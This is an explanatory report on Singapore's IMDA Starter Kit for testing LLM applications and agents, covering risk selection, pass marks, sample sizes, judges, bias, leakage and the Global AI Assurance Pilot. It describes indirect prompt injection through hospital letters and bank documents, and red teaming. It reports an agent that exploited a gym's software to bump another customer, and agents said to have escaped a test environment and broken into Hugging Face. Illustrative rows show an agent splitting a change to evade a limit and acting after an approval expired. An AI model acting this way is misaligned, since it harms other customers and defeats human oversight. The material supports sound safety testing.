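One of IMDA's case studies is close to the bottom-up approach. CREX, a startup, makes software that reads hotels' invoices and electricity bills and estimates their carbon emissions. It was most concerned about accuracy and the trust of its clients and auditors, so it ranked wrong emissions figures as the most important harm, followed by people manipulating the software into reporting zero emissions, and leaks of clients' data. The list is sensible, and it gave CREX, which hadn't known where to begin, something specific to test.

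However, travel search and booking systems may use CREX's reports to rank hotels. IMDA's account doesn't mention travellers, who might choose a hotel because of a wrong figure, or hotels that might lose bookings to a rival whose figure is wrong. Starting from what matters to those affected works only if the company has identified them all, and preferably spoken to some of them.

For most companies, the best method is probably to start with the people affected, make a short list of harms, and then spend an hour checking it against NIST's 12 risks for gaps. A reviewer should ask to see the rejected risks as well as the chosen ones, because a careless omission is easier to spot among the rejected ones.

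### A medical chatbot

IMDA illustrates its procedure with a chatbot that summarises patients' histories for medical staff and gives them triage advice, meaning advice on how urgently a patient needs care and what kind. IMDA considers inaccuracy a concern for both uses. A summary may omit something important or include a condition the patient doesn't have, and when giving triage advice the chatbot may misjudge symptoms and suggest the wrong treatment. Bias is also a concern for triage, because the chatbot might systematically recommend a lower level of care for some groups. IMDA suggests that leakage and adversarial prompts "could be less of a concern", since only staff use the tool.

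IMDA doesn't give severity and likelihood ratings for this example, so the ones below are illustrative. They are based on a hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a week, a chatbot that can search all patient records, and a nurse who reads each reply before acting on it. High severity means possible death, serious injury or lasting damage to someone's life. High likelihood means staff would miss harmful output at least once a month, medium about once a year, and low less often.

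A test of news summaries gives some evidence of how likely an inaccurate summary is. In results reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of AI, the 15 best models introduced false information in 1.8% to 5.4% of cases. At those rates, 18 to 54 of the hospital's weekly summaries would contain something false. If nurses caught 95% of them, about one to three a week would still get through. Many of the errors would be harmless, and newer models may do better, but medical records are longer and messier than news articles.

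| Use | Risk | What could go wrong | Severity | Likelihood | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Hallucination and inaccuracy | The summary omits a penicillin allergy or adds a diagnosis of diabetes | High | High | High |
| Summaries | Bias in decision making | Summaries omit more of the symptoms that women report | High | Unknown | High until tested |
| Triage | Hallucination and inaccuracy | The chatbot mistakes signs of a heart attack for indigestion | High | Medium | High |
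| Triage | Bias in decision making | Older patients get less urgent care than younger ones with the same symptoms | High | Unknown | High until tested |
| Both | Undesirable content | The chatbot gives dangerous advice about a suicidal patient | High | Low | Medium |
| Both | Data leakage | A member of staff sees the psychiatric notes of someone she isn't treating | Medium | Low | Low |
| Both | Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | The chatbot obeys a hostile instruction | Medium | Low | Low |

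IMDA names bias only for triage, but the table includes bias for both uses because a summary can affect a decision by changing what the doctor reads. The table uses "unknown" ratings because the hospital has no basis for choosing "low" until it has compared results for different groups, and a guess would look like a finding to anyone reading the table later.

Undesirable content doesn't appear in IMDA's example either. Elsewhere in the kit, IMDA puts unqualified medical advice in this category and notes that topics such as suicide call for a higher severity rating. The hospital should rate the category higher still if it opens the chatbot to patients, who are less able than nurses to recognise a dangerous answer.

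The NIST list adds two more rows. One is over-reliance, which falls under human-AI configuration. After months of accurate summaries, nurses may stop opening the full record, and the assumption that they catch 95% of errors would no longer hold. The other is value chain risk, because the developer could change the model without telling the hospital. The CBRN entry needs only a line explaining why the hospital set it aside.

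### Why leakage still matters in an internal tool

The last two rows of the table follow IMDA's suggestion that leakage and adversarial prompts are less of a concern when a tool is used internally. The suggestion has some merit because fewer people can use an internal tool, the hospital can discipline those who misuse it, and staff may have good reason to see information that the public must not. IMDA gives the example of a bank employee who can properly look up several clients' balances, though disclosing them through a public chatbot would be a serious breach.

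A hospital's staff aren't entitled to see every patient's record. If 3,000 employees can use a chatbot that searches all the records, a patient's neighbour in accounts and her former husband in radiology can read her psychiatric notes. Even one wrong reader may do lasting harm. The number of people who can use the tool matters less here than whether it shows each of them only the records they need.

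Other parts of the Starter Kit support this objection. IMDA lists health conditions and diagnoses among commonly sensitive information. It says leaks can happen when faulty access control lets a chatbot retrieve documents that the user isn't authorised to view. IMDA also describes a high-tech manufacturer whose internal chatbot gave employees access to confidential product information. Leakage was a critical concern, and the testing company Vulcan found that protections that worked in English could fail in Chinese.

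Text written by outsiders can reach the chatbot even if only staff can use it. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the system will later read. A hospital receives referral letters, forms and emails from outside every day, and a hidden sentence in one of them could make the chatbot leave out a diagnosis or add another patient's details to its reply, even if staff do nothing wrong.

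With unrestricted search, this hospital should therefore rate data leakage as high severity, at least medium likelihood and high priority. It should rate adversarial prompts as high severity and medium priority, or higher priority if the chatbot can send messages or change records. If the hospital limited each search to patients in the user's care, a leak would be less likely, and IMDA's lower rating would be easier to defend. IMDA says only that these risks "could be" less of a concern, and it recommends a few simple leakage tests even for internal applications. But a busy reader could copy the example and skip the tests.

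### Harms that have occurred

A company can check records of real incidents for harms missing from its list. According to Stanford HAI, the AI Incident Database, whose editors review cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. An OECD monitor that automatically collects news reports counted 435 in January 2026, its highest monthly total.

Both counts depend on publicity. The database favours English-language media and prominent cases, and incidents would probably increase as more people use AI, even if the systems were no more dangerous. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

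The best-documented harms come from deliberate misuse of AI. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, although they found little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. They also report that criminals and state-associated groups are using AI in cyberattacks. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of their report, highlights child sexual abuse material and personalised deepfake pornography, which disproportionately targets women and girls.

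In 2025, scammers used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to convince fans, mostly older women, that they were in a relationship with him, and some of the fans sent money. After the American retailer Joann Fabrics filed for bankruptcy that year, other scammers copied its website, took customers' payments and card details, and delivered nothing. Cybersecurity experts told reporters that AI tools can now clone a shop's site in minutes.

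Neither NIST nor IMDA gives fraud its own entry. NIST covers parts of it under information integrity, which includes impersonation, and under information security, which includes phishing. Fraud therefore justifies some of the attention NIST gives to information integrity, although Bengio and colleagues found that real-world use of AI to manipulate people's beliefs was not yet widespread. The Starter Kit barely covers fraud against a company's customers, because it is a guide to testing the company's own application. Even if Joann had tested a chatbot perfectly, scammers could still have copied its website. A bank should therefore include impersonation in its general risk register and warn its customers about it, even though it doesn't belong in the chatbot's test plan.

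Undesirable content, which is on both lists, has also caused public incidents. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler shortly after an update that relaxed its filters. A company can test for such content before launch, but the timing of this incident is a reason to repeat the selection procedure after every significant change, since a risk previously rated low may be high after an update.

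The Starter Kit has a more serious gap on emotional harm. Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose study Stanford HAI summarises, analysed more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from users of the companion app Replika and found harms that included verbal abuse, encouragement of self-harm and mistreatment within the relationship. Stanford HAI notes that most safety frameworks don't cover this last kind of harm. NIST covers it briefly, by including emotional entanglement under human-AI configuration. IMDA treats emotionally vulnerable users as a reason to rate severity higher, but none of its five risks covers dependence on a chatbot. The maker of a companion app would need to add dependence to the list, probably as the first risk.

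Incident counts are least useful for harms that the victims can't see. A fake video of an actor attracts reporters, but a patient who gets less urgent care than she should can't know that the chatbot treated a man with the same symptoms differently, and her doctor may not know either. The hospital therefore shouldn't lower its rating for bias just because it finds no news reports of biased triage advice.

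## Testing an application and setting the pass mark

Once the bank has chosen which harms to assess, it has to test its chatbot for them and decide what results are good enough for launch. IMDA's Starter Kit divides this work into three steps: setting a threshold for each risk, running the tests, and analysing the results before deciding on release.

### From testing models to testing applications

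An earlier Singapore guide to testing models, the AI Verify Foundation's 2023 draft catalogue of LLM evaluations, sorted the available tests into five categories: general capabilities, capabilities in particular fields, safety and trustworthiness, extreme risks, and undesirable uses. It also recommended a minimum set of safety tests for developers to run before releasing a model.

Those tests don't cover what the bank adds to the model, and the bank's instructions could make a safe model less safe. IMDA therefore starts with output testing, which checks only the application's replies. Component testing then examines the parts separately, which helps to explain failures.

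AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* describes an earlier version of the kit that covered only four risks. IMDA later added bias in decision making because companies had begun to use generative AI for recommendations.

### Setting the pass mark before testing

Suppose the bank tests its chatbot before setting a threshold and finds that 4% of its answers about fees are wrong. If the launch is a week away, someone will probably argue that 5% is acceptable. IMDA recommends setting thresholds before testing to prevent this, and to make companies think about which failures they can tolerate. A company may still change a threshold after testing if it has evidence and documents the change. It might tighten one because the failures were worse than expected, or relax one because staff will now check every reply.

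For severe or irreversible harms, IMDA recommends "hard gates", which allow no failures. These cover illegal content and high-stakes topics such as self-harm. If the chatbot fails even one prompt in a benchmark on these subjects, the company fixes the problem and tests again. A pass means the company has dealt with the known cases, but IMDA acknowledges that the application may still fail in others.

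For other harms, the company can compare its application with the people who did the job before, similar products, the underlying model, or the application's previous version. If none of these is available, it can run a small trial and use the results to set the threshold. Human performance is probably the best comparison for the bank, provided it marks its call centre's answers by the same rules as the chatbot's. Comparing the chatbot with its previous version is easier, but shows only that it hasn't become worse.

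Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, offers 1,600 prompts and has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. Its developer, the state technology agency GovTech, reasons that most users are harmless and that no application can resist every clever attack. An agency that used all 1,600 prompts could pass with 80 unsafe responses. If all 80 came from a set of 400 prompts asking for specialised advice, the chatbot would have answered one in five of those prompts unsafely. GovTech therefore also expects agencies to investigate any failure that could seriously mislead citizens, whatever the overall score.

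The bank's thresholds might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Risk | What the bank measures | Pass mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Answers about fees and loan terms with at least one wrong claim | At most 2% | Call centre staff got 3% wrong |
| Bias in decision making | Pairs of identical questions where changing the customer's gender changes the advice | At most 1% | The bank will investigate every changed answer |
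| Undesirable content | Replies that encourage self-harm or crime | None | Hard gate |
| Data leakage | Replies that reveal another customer's data | None | Hard gate |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Attacks that achieve their goal | None for customer data, at most 5% for the rest | The other goals are embarrassing but do little damage |

The bank also needs a limit on how many ordinary questions the chatbot may refuse, such as 3%.

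### How many prompts to use

IMDA suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more effort on unusual cases when the risk is high. The prompts should resemble what people will type, including vague questions and spelling mistakes. Experts should help write the prompts for specialised subjects.

An example constructed for this report shows how much a clean result proves. Suppose the chatbot answers 300 prompts without a failure, and the prompts are independent and representative of customers' questions. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 good answers in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. With three failures, the observed rate would be 1%, but the upper limit would be about 2.6%.

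The bank's pass mark for wrong answers is 2%, so three failures in 300 would pass on the observed rate but not on the upper limit. The bank should decide beforehand which of the two has to meet the pass mark. If it chooses the upper limit, the chatbot can get only one of the 300 answers wrong. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives these upper limits:

| Prompts | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with three failures |
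|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.8% |

An application that passes all 50 prompts, the upper end of IMDA's suggested minimum for a narrow topic, could still have a failure rate of almost 6%. Fifty prompts may be enough to find an obvious problem, but a perfect score on them is weak evidence that a problem is rare.

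The assumption of independence often fails. In one case from the AI Verify Foundation's pilot with outside testers, the testing company AIDX generated 680 prompts from 68 seed questions. This is an efficient way to search for weaknesses, but ten variations on one question tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information about the overall failure rate than ten separate questions would. Similarly, running the same 300 prompts three times doesn't produce 900 independent results. Repeated runs are useful for checking whether the answers are consistent, and IMDA recommends looking at the average, best and worst scores across them.

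Detecting very rare failures takes an impractical number of prompts. IMDA estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts, but this figure is much too low. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is about 63%. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

### Automated judges

A simple program can mark these answers by checking for the right fee, but it may miss a correct answer that is worded differently. Many companies therefore use a second language model as a judge, with written criteria. IMDA warns that such judges can be inconsistent between runs and biased towards longer replies, and that they may share the weaknesses of the system under test. A judge fine-tuned for one kind of decision is more consistent but harder to reuse. IMDA recommends that human experts check a sample of the verdicts.

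Even a fairly accurate judge can give a misleading total when failures are rare. In another author's example, the chatbot gives 1,000 answers, and 20 of them (2%) are bad. The judge catches 90% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Good answers | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

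The judge flags 6.7% of the answers, more than three times the true failure rate, and 49 of the 67 flags (about 73%) are false. A chatbot that meets the bank's 2% pass mark would therefore appear to fail badly. Improvements would also barely change the score. If the bank halved the true failure rate to 1%, the judge would still flag 5.85% of answers.

The bank can correct the total if it knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. It subtracts the false alarm rate from the share of flagged answers, then divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate: (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02. But the correction is only as accurate as the bank's estimates of those error rates.

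If people read the 67 flagged answers, they would find the false alarms but not the two bad answers the judge missed. A random sample of 100 unflagged answers would probably contain neither of them. To estimate the detection rate, the bank needs a separate set of answers that people have already marked, including many bad ones. It should build a new set when it changes the judge's task, since a model that recognises insults well may be poor at spotting wrong fees.

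### Testing for hallucination and inaccuracy

The basic test is to ask questions with known answers and count how many replies match. Matching is difficult because two correct replies can use different words, and replies with opposite meanings can differ by only one, as in "you can repay early without a fee" and "you can't repay early without a fee". For long replies, IMDA suggests splitting the text into separate claims and measuring precision, the share of the chatbot's claims that are correct, and completeness, the share of the expected claims that it included. If the chatbot makes five claims, four of them correct, and the expected answer contains six, its precision is 80% and its completeness is 67%.

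When there is no model answer, the tester can check whether the source documents support each claim. IMDA calls this grounding. A grounded answer can still be false. If the chatbot accurately quotes last year's fee table, it gets a perfect grounding score but gives the customer the wrong fee, so someone also has to check that the documents are current.

Summaries need a further measure, because a summary that copied the whole source would be perfectly grounded and complete. IMDA suggests comparing the summary's length with that of the original. The developers of GPT-Legal, a tool that summarises Singapore court judgments, compared the wording of its summaries with reference summaries, checked whether each sentence reflected the meaning of the judgment, and had people look for subtle errors. After these tests, they changed the product to highlight paragraphs with weak support in the source,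 which gives lawyers a better idea of what to check.

The tester also has to ask questions that the chatbot shouldn't answer. GovTech's free tool KnowOrNot removes one piece of information at a time from a set of documents and checks whether the model still answers the question that depended on it. The bank could remove its early repayment fee, for example. A chatbot that still quoted a fee would be guessing or relying on its training data, even if the number was correct.

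### Testing for bias in decision making

IMDA describes two tests for bias. Parity testing compares results across groups, using cases with known correct decisions. Perturbation testing changes one detail that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the person's gender, and measures how often the decision changes. Testers should also try indirect clues, such as a mention of National Service on a CV, which in Singapore suggests a male citizen.

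The hospital's triage chatbot from the earlier example shows why parity testing needs correct decisions to compare with. In this hypothetical case, the chatbot recommends urgent care for 120 of 200 patients in group A (60%) and 96 of 200 in group B (48%), a gap of 12 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is √(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.48 × 0.52/200), or about 4.9 points, which multiplied by 1.96 gives a margin of 9.7. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 2 to 22 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

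The result doesn't show that the chatbot is biased, because patients in group A may have had more serious symptoms. It also doesn't show which group got worse advice, since the chatbot might be sending too many of group A to urgent care or too few of group B.

To find out, doctors could judge the same cases without knowing the patients' groups. Suppose they decide that 100 patients in each group needed urgent care, and the chatbot had recommended it for 95 of those in group A but only 80 in group B. The share of urgent cases that it recognises, called the true positive rate, matters most here because a missed emergency can kill someone. The chatbot would also have recommended unnecessary urgent care for more patients in group A (25) than in group B (16).

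The US four-fifths rule, a popular rule of thumb from employment decisions, would have missed all this. Under the rule, a group's rate of favourable outcomes calls for investigation if it is below 80% of the reference group's. In this example, 48% is exactly 80% of 60%, so the chatbot would just pass. Equal rates can also hide unequal treatment if one group is sicker than the other.

Perturbation testing avoids the problem of different symptoms by using the same case twice. The formula above doesn't apply to such pairs, because the two answers aren't independent. The hospital should count how many recommendations changed and in which direction.

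Companies also have to choose which kind of fairness matters most, because no system can satisfy every definition at once. IMDA suggests considering whether a person will review the output. A recruiter who checks every recommended candidate can reject unsuitable ones, so the company can focus on making sure the tool doesn't miss good ones.

### Testing for undesirable content and data leakage

The usual metric for undesirable content is the violation rate, the share of replies that break the company's written rules. IMDA advises testers to include openly malicious, ambiguous and harmless requests, because filters that catch a threat may miss an insinuation. Testers should report results separately for each kind of harm.

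Public benchmarks are a reasonable starting point. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has a public set with 100 prompts in each of 12 categories. It isn't specific to Southeast Asia, so a Singapore company might add RabakBench, which tests in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

Refusals don't prove that an application is safe, though they are easily mistaken for proof. XSTest, another public benchmark, therefore mixes 200 unsafe requests with 250 safe ones that resemble them. A company still has to work out why its application refused a request. The bank's chatbot should decline a question about cooking knives because it is there to discuss loans, but if it declines "how do I kill off my debt?", its filter is probably reacting to the word "kill".

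For data leakage, the main metric is the share of test prompts that produce information the user shouldn't see. IMDA also suggests a compliance rate, which counts every reply where the chatbot complies with a request for private data, even if the data it gives is wrong. If the chatbot agrees to provide a customer's address and then invents one, nothing has leaked, but its agreeing to the request is still a problem for the bank.

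Most of the prompts should ask for particular information that the application can reach, because generic ones such as "give me a credit card number" can miss leaks. The bank could add a fictional customer with a unique account number to its records, then try to extract that number while logged in as another customer. If the number, known as a canary, appears in a reply, it proves a leak without exposing a real person's data. IMDA recommends using canaries sparingly because they can affect how the application behaves.

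A search for account numbers will also miss a reply such as "she missed two payments after losing her job". The bank needs a judge, human or automated, that can recognise private information in ordinary sentences. No standard benchmark can replace this work, because each company holds different data.

### Testing resistance to adversarial prompts

The usual metric here is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. IMDA also recommends measuring how well the application does its normal job, both with and without an attack. If the chatbot normally answers 96% of loan questions correctly but only 70% when a hostile instruction is present, customers get worse answers even if no attack succeeds.

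Testing only what users type leaves out attacks that reach the application through documents, emails or web pages. The tester should measure these attacks separately. Suppose 150 attacks are made through the chat window and 50 through documents. If 1 of the 150 and 5 of the 50 succeed, the overall success rate is 3%, but the rate for documents is 10%.

The bank has to define success before the test. Revealing a customer's income is a much more serious failure than revealing the chatbot's instructions. The success rate also depends on the attackers' skill, so a low rate on a fixed list of attacks may rise when someone adapts to the chatbot's replies. IMDA presents these tests as one part of security work, not a substitute for the rest.

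### Red teaming and the nine-country exercise

A benchmark tests for failures that someone has anticipated. In red teaming, people or programs look for other failures by following up on the system's replies. IMDA includes harmless conversations as well as hostile ones, since ordinary users can also cause a failure over several messages. Besides counting unsafe replies, testers can record how many messages it took to get one.

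In November and December 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence, a US non-profit that runs AI evaluations, organised a red-teaming exercise on cultural bias. It covered nine countries: China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Experts in fields such as linguistics and cultural studies drew up a taxonomy of how stereotypes appear in their countries, then tested language models for those stereotypes in their languages.

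They found that cultural bias was not uncommon in everyday use, even when nobody was trying to provoke it. Gender bias was the most common kind, mostly in situations involving women and caregiving. Bias about race, religion and ethnicity came next, especially about minorities, followed by geographical bias involving people from capital cities or economically developed regions.

The design has a clear advantage over translating an American test, because a translator can render a stereotype accurately without knowing whether anyone in Vietnam holds it. The finding about everyday use also matters to deployers, because they can't dismiss the results as the product of tricks their customers would never try.

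IMDA's summary in the kit ranks the kinds of bias but gives no rates. Rates wouldn't show how often ordinary users encounter bias anyway, because the testers were looking for it. The bank can use such an exercise to find out what to test, then write a representative set of prompts to estimate how often bias occurs. IMDA similarly used the data from its exercise to help build new benchmarks.

### Finding the cause of a failure

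If the chatbot quotes the wrong early repayment fee, it either retrieved the wrong page of the loan guide or retrieved the right page and ignored or misread it. IMDA compares this to an open-book exam in which the student may open the wrong chapter or misunderstand the right one. The bank can tell which happened by comparing the retrieved pages with the ones the question needed. Better instructions to the model won't help if the search never finds the fee table.

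A company can test a component by itself or compare the whole application with and without it. The first method suits filters. If a filter missed a threat, the tester looks at the score it gave. A very low score means the filter didn't recognise the threat. If the score was just below the blocking level, lowering that level might help, though it would also block more harmless messages.

The second method suits the written instructions that tell the model how to behave. If private data leaks as often with the instructions as without them, they aren't reducing leaks. The bank should rerun all its tests after changing the instructions, because an instruction that stops one kind of failure may cause another.

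Component testing can also find problems even when the chatbot's answers are correct. The chatbot may retrieve an irrelevant page but still quote the right fee, because the model got the fee from another source. It would probably keep quoting the old fee after the bank changed it.

### Deciding on release and retesting

The bank now compares its results with its thresholds, but IMDA advises against relying on the pass or fail alone. A chatbot with 99% accuracy may still give dangerous answers in the other 1%. Someone should read the failures, group them by topic and severity, and check whether the judge marked them correctly. A very poor score sometimes means the judge is faulty, so it is worth trying a small test before paying for a large one.

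Suppose the bank finds five wrong answers in 300, or 1.7%. The chatbot passes if the 2% threshold applies to the observed rate. Four of the answers confuse two similar loans, and the fifth tells a customer that she can skip a payment without penalty. Because of the fifth, the bank would have good reason to delay the launch, or to keep the chatbot from answering questions about missed payments until it fixes the cause.

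IMDA recommends scheduled reviews after launch, using a small selection of the original prompts. It also recommends using new prompts when users report problems and repeating the original tests after any significant change, such as a new model, new instructions or a new connection to another system.

The bank can compare versions of its chatbot by repeating the same prompts. But if it keeps fixing the chatbot until it passes a fixed set of 300, the final score shows only that the chatbot can handle those 300, and the upper limits calculated earlier no longer apply. The bank should reserve some prompts for the release decision and hide them from the people who make the fixes.

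### Can anyone pass by setting a low threshold?

The Starter Kit would not prevent a company from setting its own pass mark at 60% accuracy, scoring 61% and announcing that its product had passed Singapore's safety tests.

IMDA argues that no single threshold could suit every application. An invented fact does little harm in a poem, but one from a medical chatbot could injure someone. IMDA instead lets companies choose their own thresholds, but expects them to do so before testing, document any change, allow no failures for the worst harms, and compare the application with people or other products. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for UK public bodies, similarly has teams document target values at the planning stage.

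The argument against a universal threshold is convincing, but the limits work only if someone outside the project can see the records. The kit doesn't require a company to publish its thresholds or have anyone else approve them. A company could also choose a weak competitor for comparison, or set a careless threshold in advance and then follow it faithfully.

A claim that an application "passed" means little without the threshold, the number of prompts and the number of failures. A reviewer should also ask who approved the threshold, when, and whether it changed after the first results. If two banks set very different thresholds for similar chatbots, they should be able to explain why.

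Common benchmarks would let outsiders compare scores even when companies set different pass marks. IMDA hopes they will lead to leaderboards for applications, but several of its own benchmarks, including those on Singapore law and general facts, were still in development in January 2026. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said in a February speech (*Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*) that standards would eventually be necessary, and that users also needed assurance that a system had met them. In April, IMDA's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced work on international standards.

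### When the application takes actions

Suppose the bank now lets its chatbot change customers' repayment dates, which makes the chatbot an agent. Testing then needs to cover the agent's actions as well as its final message, because the agent may do something harmful before giving a good final message.

*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia whose task was to book a gym class. The agent exploited a flaw in the gym's software and took another customer off the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have counted this as a success.

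Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 as voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Its main principle is that humans remain accountable for what the agents do. It recommends requiring human approval for steps such as irreversible ones, and regularly auditing whether that oversight still works. It also advises companies to test, before deployment, whether the agent completes whole tasks accurately, follows policy and uses its tools properly. According to the AI Verify Foundation, an update in May 2026 added case studies of organisations applying the advice.

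The framework left the detailed test methods for later. Computer Weekly reported that IMDA was already working on testing guidelines for agents that would build on the Starter Kit. IMDA announced the result, the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability, on 14 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), its four steps are identifying risks, designing tests, analysing results and logs, and continuous monitoring and retesting.

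The biggest change is in what testers examine. Chee lists the tools an agent uses, the information it accesses, the decisions it makes, any unauthorised actions it takes, whether it respects permissions, and whether its safeguards work. In the invented examples below, a customer asks the bank's agent to move her payment from the 1st of the month to the 15th, and each time the agent replies that it has done so.

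| What to check | Acceptable run | Failure that the reply would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent uses the payment calendar | It also opens the tool for changing credit limits |
| Information accessed | It reads her loan record | It reads her husband's record too |
| Decisions | It checks whether her contract allows the change | It assumes that the contract does |
| Permissions | It may move a payment by at most seven days, so it asks a member of staff to make the change | It gets round the limit by making two changes of seven days each |
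| Safeguards | It waits for a person to approve the extra interest | The approval request expires and it goes ahead |

The bank therefore needs a complete log of the agent's actions, and thresholds for the individual steps as well as the result. Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time, independently of the others, will complete the whole task without a mistake only about 90% of the time.

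Unauthorised actions are an obvious place for a hard gate, but passing it would not rule them out. If the agent completes 300 representative test tasks without an unauthorised action, the upper limit on the rate of such actions is again about 1%, which could still mean 100 a month at 10,000 tasks a month. The bank therefore has good reason to begin with small, reversible changes and monitor all of them.

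Testing also becomes riskier, because an agent with real access can change real accounts. The bank should use copies of its systems with fictional customers, and check that the agent can't reach anything else. Chee reports that in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the AI software repository Hugging Face to complete a task. OpenAI hadn't intended the attack.

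The new kit doesn't settle what counts as good enough for an agent. A week before the kit's launch, the government said it was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for more autonomous systems, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that work on safeguards and standards was continuing in November.

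The *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* recommends checking that people can override an agent, which the bank can test without waiting for a standard. A member of staff could stop the agent halfway through changing a repayment date, then look at the customer's account. If the agent has cancelled the old date without setting a new one, the interruption could cause the customer to miss a payment.

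## Using an independent tester

The bank's staff could run all of these tests themselves, but they want the chatbot to launch, so anyone who reads their results has to trust that they didn't choose easy prompts or mark the answers generously. An outside firm has less reason to do either, and it may know attacks that nobody at the bank has thought of.

In Singapore's 2024 framework, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation compared outside testing to independent checks in finance and healthcare. They noted that more companies were using external audits to win users' trust as well as to comply with regulations. They also asked how to test and who should do it. They expected outside testers to start with the same benchmarks as developers. Later, bodies such as ISO could turn common methods into standards, which would make results comparable. The testers would have to be competent and independent, and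 an accreditation scheme could eventually check for both.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

IMDA and the foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to learn how outside testing works on real products. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 17 organisations each put forward one AI application, and 16 specialist testing firms took part. About half of the 33 participants came from Singapore, and the rest came from Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, the UK and the US.

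Each application had to use a large language model, or a similar model that also handles images or sound, and had to be live or due to launch. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application, and had to test the whole application, not just the model. Process checks didn't count. Some deployers found their own tester, and the foundation matched the others with one. Two applications had two testers. One firm, Ragas, only gave advice.

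The applications came from ten industries, including banking, insurance, healthcare and software. Nine were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve were for staff and five for outside users. Most of them summarised text or answered questions from a set of documents, and only three involved agents. These six give an idea of the range:

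| Deployer | Application | Tester | What the tester looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi General Hospital | Summaries of medical reports, with recommended follow-up | SoftServe | Wrong facts or wrong recommendations |
| Changi Airport | Chatbot for passengers | PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI | Unsafe content, invented answers and needless refusals |
| Standard Chartered | Draft emails from wealth managers to clients | PwC | Invented or contradictory claims, and drafts that varied too much |
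| MIND Interview | Screening of job candidates | Fairly AI | Different results by sex and race |
| NCS | Assistant that rewrites software code | Parasoft | Breaches of security and compliance rules |
| CheckMate | Checker for scams and false claims | Advai | Ways to make it label a scam as genuine |

The deployers decided which risks mattered most, and the pairs tested some of them in the time available. Inaccuracy was a priority in 15 cases. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use, such as those on investment advice, each came up in nine. Only five pairs used ready-made benchmarks. Ten simulated unusual situations, nine used test data specific to the application, and seven tried red teaming. Most used both people and a language model to judge the results.

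### What went wrong and what the organisers concluded

Finding suitable test data was the most common problem, in 13 of the 17 cases. Changi General Hospital had old patient records, but medical experts had to make new annotations for some of them before a program could use them for marking. Five pairs had trouble with the connection to the application or its speed, and five with confidentiality or security. Four couldn't see enough of the steps inside the application, four needed more time from experts than they could easily get, and three struggled because the same input produced different answers.

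Some difficulties came from the applications themselves. In AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025), the participants admit that they hadn't anticipated how a large volume of test prompts would affect the defences against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with requests. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) reports that the design of the hospital's application limited what the tester could examine and the hospital's ability to act on the results.

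The tests took longer to plan than to run. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, and a few spent hundreds. Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, although two ran tens of thousands or more.

Even a familiar metric could mean different things. A "faithfulness" score may count claims that the source documents support, or claims that they don't contradict. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer she can pause her payments for a month, and its source document, the loan guide, doesn't mention pauses. The claim fails on the first definition but passes on the second. A buyer who sees only a faithfulness score of 97% can't tell which definition the tester used.

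The AI Verify Foundation drew four recommendations from the pilot: choose tests to suit the use, expect to create test data, check the steps inside the application, and use language models as judges with care. It also found that human experts were essential at every stage. The hospital case illustrates the third recommendation. SoftServe compared the facts the application had extracted with an expert's list, then used ordinary code to work out what the medical guideline recommended for those facts. These two extra checks made it easier to find the cause of a bad summary and didn't need a language model as a judge.

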